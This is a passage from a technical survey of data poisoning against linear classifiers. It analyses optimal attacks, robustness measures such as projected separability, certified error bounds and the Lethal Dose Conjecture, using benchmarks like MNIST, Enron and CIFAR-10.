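This tends to zero as the training set grows, but slowly. With K = 1 and b = 0.09, the penalty weight used for most datasets, e must be about 0.000002 to guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point. The required number of examples grows like 1/e², so this would take something like 200 billion examples. The theorem therefore justifies studying distributions in principle, but it gives no guarantee for a dataset of 13,000 digit images.

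Theorem 4.5 shows that the attacker can always do the most damage by using the whole budget, provided that clean examples can also be used as poison. As with reachable targets, the attacker can use up any surplus without changing the trained model. An attack that does less damage at a higher ratio than at a lower one therefore cannot be optimal. This was true of several of the attacks on Enron.

### Two classes on a line

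Theorem 5.3 gives the exact effect of the optimal attack in one setting. Each example has a single feature x, and the two classes are equally common. Within each class, x is normally distributed, with the same standard deviation σ for both. The attacker can add points with any x between −u and u and either label. The learner minimises the hinge loss over classifiers that predict the sign of wx + b, where w is either 1 or −1.

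Suya and colleagues prove that the optimal poison needs at most two distinct examples, x = u labelled −1 and x = −u labelled +1, where −u and u are the ends of the permitted range. Depending on the case, the attacker uses them to move the decision boundary or to reverse the classifier.

Suppose the class means are −2 and 2 and σ is 1. The clean model has w = 1 and b = 0, and misclassifies 2.28% of examples. To move the boundary, the attacker puts all the poison on one of the two examples. Each copy changes the slope of the total loss with respect to b by 1, however large u is. As the boundary moves towards one class, more of that class falls inside the hinge loss's margin, which changes the slope in the opposite direction. At ρ = 3%, the two effects cancel when b has moved by 0.124. The error rises from 2.28% to 3.03% in one class and falls to 1.68% in the other. The average error is then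 2.36%, so the best possible attack adds less than 0.1 percentage points.

To reverse the classifier, the attacker splits the poison equally between the two examples. With w = 1, each one has a loss of 1 + u, and with w = −1 it has none. The average clean loss is 0.083 with w = 1 and 3.000 with w = −1, so training switches to w = −1 once

ρ·(1 + u) ≥ 2.917

At ρ = 3%, this happens when u reaches 96.2. The error then jumps from 2.36% to 97.7%.

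The same calculation for other distances between the classes, with σ = 1 and ρ = 3%, gives the following.

| Class means | Clean error | Error after the best shift | Smallest u that reverses the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 15.87% | 15.93% | 52.7 |
| ±2 | 2.28% | 2.36% | 96.2 |
| ±3 | 0.13% | 0.32% | 132.1 |
| ±4 | 0.003% | 0.27% | 165.7 |

When classes are farther apart, the poisoned error is lower and the attacker needs more extreme points to reverse the classifier. Suya and colleagues call well-separated data robust in this sense. But the increase in error from poisoning grows with separation, from 0.07 to 0.26 points down the table. When the classes are far apart, few clean examples lie near the margin to hold the boundary in place, so the same poison moves it farther. The theorem therefore supports a link between separation and final error better than one between separation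 and the increase in error, which the benchmark comparison measures.

Restricting w to 1 or −1 also greatly understates what distant poison can do. Suppose a simpler clean set has half its examples at x = 1 labelled +1 and half at x = −1 labelled −1. If w has to be 1 or −1, reversing the classifier at ρ = 3% requires a u of at least 65.7. If w can take any value, a u just above 33.3 is enough, because the poison only has to push w slightly below zero. Training then returns w = −1/u, which misclassifies every clean example.

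Suya and colleagues left the theory for unrestricted w to future work but simulated that case. The error rose gradually with u instead of jumping, and rose more for classes with more overlap. They explain that extreme poison makes the learner reduce w, which brings the scores of the clean examples closer together, so a small shift of the boundary affects more examples.

### Three measurements for real datasets

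To apply these ideas to data with many features, Suya and colleagues reduce each example to its score w·x under the clean model and then measure three quantities.

- Projected separability (Sep) is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- Projected standard deviation (SD) is the spread of scores within the classes. Its square is the average of the two class variances, weighted by class size.
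- Projected constraint size (Size) is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that any permitted example can have.

Multiplying the weights by a constant scales Sep, SD and Size by the same factor, so the comparison between datasets uses the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. A robust dataset is expected to have high values of both.

Their Theorem 5.7 limits the error that any attack can cause. For the hinge loss without a penalty, it is

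poisoned error ≤ (average clean loss of the clean model) + ρ·(1 + Size)

The proof uses the same argument as the 2017 certificate described in the previous section, with the clean model as the comparison model. It also requires the clean model's decision boundary to lie within the range of permitted scores, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. Without this condition, the poison's loss can exceed the bound. For example, if w = 1, b = 0 and the attacker could add only values between 10 and 11, Size would be 1 and the formula would limit each poison point's loss to 2, but a point at 11 labelled −1 would have a loss of 12. Suya and colleagues note that the condition usually holds, because clean examples from both classes are normally permitted.

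Of Sep, SD and Size, only Size appears in the theorem, and a small Size limits every attack. The argument for Sep and SD is informal. If the classes are far apart and compact, most clean examples have large margins, so the clean loss is small.

The bound is often far too high to be useful. In the example with class means at ±2, it limits the error to 41% when u is 5 and to 131% when u is 20, although the optimal attack reaches 2.36% in both cases. The bound is so high because it counts the hinge loss instead of errors, includes the loss on the poison, and assumes that every poison point is as bad as possible for the clean model.

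A better comparison model gives a tighter bound. Suya and colleagues searched for the model that minimises it and obtained upper limits on the error of 20.1% for MNIST 1–7 and 34.9% for Dogfish at a 3% poisoning ratio. The best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. The limits are approximate because they apply to the training loss and assume that the error on fresh data is no higher. So the theory does not establish that MNIST 1–7 is robust at 3%, since an undiscovered attack could still make the error more than five times as high as known attacks do.

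### How well the measurements fit the benchmarks

| Dataset | Increase in SVM error | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Both ratios separate the datasets into three groups: the three that lost about 3 points of accuracy, the two that lost 7 or 8, and the two versions of Enron. They do not match the order of losses within the first group, where Adult has the highest ratios but lost the most accuracy. For logistic regression, Sep/SD is also lower for Adult (4.62) than for Dogfish (5.03), although Dogfish lost more than twice as much accuracy.

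Enron's low Sep/Size fits the one-feature theory. In the Gaussian table above, the classifier reverses when Sep/Size falls to about 0.02, and only the two versions of Enron are below that. The comparison is rough, because Enron has many features and its poisoned classifier still classified about 65% of the examples correctly.

Seven datasets are also few for testing two measurements, and they are not independent. They come from only four sources, since three are pairs of MNIST digits and two are versions of Enron. Suya and colleagues add an eighth, the IMDB film reviews, with a Sep/SD of 2.57 and a Sep/Size of 0.002. IMDB lost 19.1 points, less than Enron, even though its Sep/Size is lower. But the 19.1 figure comes from an earlier experiment in which the developer removed outliers.

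Adult's place in the table depends on which test examples are measured. The ratios above use only those that the clean model classifies correctly. On all test examples, Adult's Sep/SD drops from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15, while the other datasets change much less. Suya and colleagues defend the restriction on the grounds that poison can add errors only among examples that the model previously classified correctly. They report that measurements on all the examples track the final error better than they track the increase in error. This is reasonable, but Adult, the dataset that best shows the difference between clean error and vulnerability, fits the explanation only under this restriction.

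### Changing the data and the attacker's limits

Suya and colleagues describe their results as correlations, but they also ran preliminary experiments to look for causes. In one, on MNIST 1–7, they let the attacker use pixel values from 0 to c instead of 0 to 1. The clean data and the clean model stayed the same, so only Size changed.

| Largest pixel value c | Sep/Size | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
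| 1 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 15.6 |

An optimal attacker can't do worse with more options, so the direction of the effect was certain in advance, and the experiment measured its size. At c = 5, MNIST 1–7 had the same Sep/Size as Dogfish and lost almost the same accuracy. Real images cannot have such pixel values, so MNIST is hard to poison partly because poison has to be a valid image.

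Separability is harder to test on its own, because changing the clean data also changes the model and therefore Size. Suya and colleagues replaced the digits farthest from the boundary with extra copies of those closest to it. After ten rounds, each replacing 3% of the correctly classified digits, Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55 and the damage rose from 2.4 to 8.1 points, but Sep/Size also fell, from 0.23 to 0.12. In the previous experiment, doubling the pixel range lowered Sep/Size to the same 0.12 without changing Sep/SD, and the damage was only 3.6 points. This suggests that bringing the classes closer together increases the damage by more than the lower Sep/Size alone would.

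Filtering out suspicious points can also reduce Size. Suya and colleagues combined two filters that Steinhardt and colleagues had used. The sphere filter removes points far from the centre of their class, and the slab filter removes points that lie too far out along the line between the two centres.

The filters cut the damage on MNIST 1–7 from 7.7 points to 1.0, but raised the clean error from 1.2% to 2.4%. This dataset was attacked at a 10% ratio because 3% did so little. On Dogfish, the filters roughly halved the damage. On Enron, they raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11, about the same as for the filtered Dogfish data, but the attack still caused 25.6 points of damage. Enron's Sep/SD stayed at 1.18, compared with 5.14 for Dogfish, so limiting the poison seems to help much less when the classes overlap.

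Better features can move the classes apart. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from LeNet, a small early network, and from a ResNet-18 saved at several points in its training. As the features improved, Sep/SD and Sep/Size rose and the damage from poisoning fell. Each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the damage. When they excluded trucks and ships from the data used to train LeNet and the ResNet, which is more realistic, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size. Across the ResNet-18 versions, the number of training passes alone had a correlation of −0.99 with the damage. Many properties of a network improve together during training, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of them makes the classifier robust.

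The measurements work less well for comparing different kinds of neural network. Suya and colleagues calculated them from the features in a network's last layer. With small convolutional networks trained on both datasets, CIFAR-10 had much lower ratios than MNIST and, as expected, lost more accuracy. With a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 had higher ratios than MNIST (6.36 and 0.24 against 4.58 and 0.10) but still lost more accuracy (13.7 points against 9.6).

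### What poison can force on any learner

Older theoretical work concerns how much error an attacker can force when the data distribution is as unfavourable as possible. In the malicious-noise model, which Valiant introduced in 1985, each training example independently has some probability, corresponding to the poisoned share λ, of coming from an attacker instead of the true distribution. Kearns and Li proved the main limit, which *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates: no learner can guarantee an error below e if the noise rate is e/(1 + e) or higher. The attacker can therefore force an error equal to the poisoning ratio ρ.

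Suppose there are only two possible inputs, A and B. The learner knows A's label but has to learn B's from the data. Of 1,000 clean examples, 970 show A and 30 show B with its true label. The attacker adds 30 examples of B with the wrong label. B now appears equally often with each label, so the data would look the same if the other label were the true one. Whichever label the learner chooses for B, it is wrong on 3% of clean examples in one of the two cases. More data won't help if the proportions stay the same.

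A learner that may randomise its predictions can halve this error by tossing a fair coin to label B. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that no learner can guarantee an error below ρ/2 and gives an algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to it with a reasonable number of examples. This bound also explains the different threshold in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), which states that learning to error e becomes impossible once the noise rate exceeds 2e/(1 + 2e), the rate at which ρ/2 equals e.

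These results do not explain the benchmarks. In the *ICML 2023 rebuttal*, Lu and colleagues call the hard distributions rather contrived. These distributions consist of two points, and the attacker flips the labels. A real dataset may have no group of inputs whose labels the learner can infer only from a few examples. Accuracy on both MNIST 1–7 and MNIST 6–9 fell by slightly less than the 3 points that a 3% poisoning ratio can force in the worst case.

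Poisoning did ten times as much damage on Enron as is unavoidable in the worst case. The limit of ρ applies to the best learner for the task, not to an SVM. If some classifier gets nearly all the clean data right, a learner that minimises the number of training errors comes close to ρ. On Filtered Enron, the clean model gets about 0.2% of emails wrong. After the attacker adds 3% poison, that model makes at most 3.2 errors per 100 clean emails, counting those on the poison. The classifier with the fewest errors overall can make no more than that, so it gets at most 3.2% of the clean training emails wrong. The SVM's error was 33.3%, so about 30 points of the damage came from minimising the hinge loss instead of the number of errors.

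Developers use the hinge loss because finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors can take an impractical amount of computation. Under the hinge loss, however, a badly misclassified example counts for more than one error. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) bounds the resulting error in the worst case. Suppose all scores lie between −B and B, and some classifier gives all but a share ν of the data a margin of at least 1. Minimising the hinge loss then gives an error below (B + 1)·ν, and no convex loss can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than a factor of about two. With B = 10 and ν = 1%, the error could approach 11%. The factor B + 1 plays the same role as 1 + Size in the bound above, so that bound's dependence on Size is not just a weakness of its proof.

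### When minimising the hinge loss is provably safe

Conditions on the clean data can guarantee that an ordinary hinge-loss learner resists poison. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, gives two such conditions for a setting where all examples, clean and poisoned, have length at most 1 and the learner limits the size of the weights.

The first condition is that some linear classifier separates the clean classes, with every clean example at least a distance γ from its boundary. The second, which Talwar calls the dense pancakes condition, limits how many examples can be isolated. The negative examples are first flipped so that both classes point the same way. Then, for any direction, a thin slice of the data around most examples, perpendicular to that direction, must contain at least a share q of the data.

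If both conditions hold and the attacker can add any example of length at most 1, the learner gets almost all clean data right as long as

ρ < q·γ/2

The proof uses the balance of gradients, as in the earlier sections. Suppose the trained model gets a clean example wrong. Then it also gives low margins to all the examples in the slice around it. Each of those examples pulls the weights towards the true separator with a force of at least about γ, while each poison point can pull back with a force of at most 1. If there is too little poison to balance the slice, the gradient isn't zero, so training hasn't finished. The slice has to be dense for this argument to work, because the poison could balance the pull of a few clean examples.

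With q = 20% and γ = 0.1, the guarantee covers ratios up to 1%. The two conditions resemble the measurements of Suya and colleagues, since γ compares the gap between the classes with the size of the space available to poison. But the pancake condition also depends on the shape of the clean data, so Sep and SD alone do not determine whether it holds.

The limit is much higher if the attacker can only flip labels. With d features, the clean examples point in many different directions, so the pulls of flipped examples mostly cancel. Talwar shows that, for data from suitably regular distributions, flipping a constant fraction of the labels has almost no effect on accuracy if γ is at least a constant times 1/√d. An attacker who chooses the features can make all the poison pull in the same direction, which is why the general guarantee shrinks with γ.

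Without conditions of this kind, even mild noise can cause lasting errors. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015) shows that, however small the limit on label noise, there are distributions on which minimising the hinge loss gives a classifier that is worse than the best one by a fixed amount, however much data is used.

Later work still assumes dense slices but changes the learner. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) weights each example in the hinge loss so that the poison cannot pull strongly in any one direction. The learner then tolerates a constant fraction of arbitrary poison, rather than a fraction that shrinks with γ. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) applies a similar analysis to classifiers that use only a few of many features. These results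 show that data with this structure contain enough information for a learner to withstand far more poison than the guarantee for plain training allows. They do not explain why an ordinary SVM resists poison on MNIST, because the reweighting is a defence.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A different explanation for robustness is that some tasks need very little data. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) consider an attacker who wants the learner to get one particular test input wrong and who can both add and remove training examples. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gets that input right with reasonable probability. They conjecture that with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n changes, and that beyond this limit the attacker can reduce the learner to guessing.

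The intuition is that if about one example in n is poisoned, a random sample of n examples will probably contain poison. The conjecture has been proved for a few tasks, including one where every input has its own arbitrary label, so the learner can only memorise. With 1,000 possible inputs, a learner needs about n = 1,000 examples before it can expect to see the test input once. A training set of N = 50,000 contains that input about 50 times, so changing about N/n = 50 examples is enough to mislead any learner.

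A more general argument compares two distributions that call for different answers on the test input. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing, on average, δN of the N training examples. When δ is small, the distributions are hard to distinguish, so the learner needs many examples and the attacker needs few changes.

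Wang and colleagues apply this argument to normally distributed classes with the same spread in every direction. Fewer changes are needed when the test input is more nearly equidistant from the two nearest class centres. This agrees with the result for two classes on a line, where poison affects the examples near the boundary first.

If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting method from the previous section, is as good as any defence up to a constant factor. When each part has n examples, N/n models vote, so overturning a clear majority takes a number of changes proportional to N/n. If a learner needs less data, the parts can be smaller and more models can vote. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the voting models on altered copies of images as well as the originals, a standard way to get more from limited data. At similar accuracy, the number of changes the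 method could certifiably tolerate roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

The conjecture is of little use for estimating the damage one poison set can do to a whole test set, for reasons that Suya and colleagues set out. It lets the attacker remove clean examples and choose different changes for each test input, but in indiscriminate poisoning the same points have to mislead the model on many inputs at once. On CIFAR-10, the improved voting method cannot guarantee any correct predictions once the attacker can change 250 of the 50,000 training images, or 0.5%. The strongest known indiscriminate attack, at six times that ratio, lowers an ordinary network's accuracy only from 95% to 81%. Suya and colleagues think it unlikely that an undiscovered attack could bring the accuracy to zero at 0.5%, though nobody has proved it impossible.

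The conjecture also does not account for the constraint set. In the MNIST experiment above, allowing brighter pixels in the poison raised the damage from 2.4 points to 15.6. But n and N/n stayed the same, because a learner still needs the same number of clean images to tell a one from a seven.
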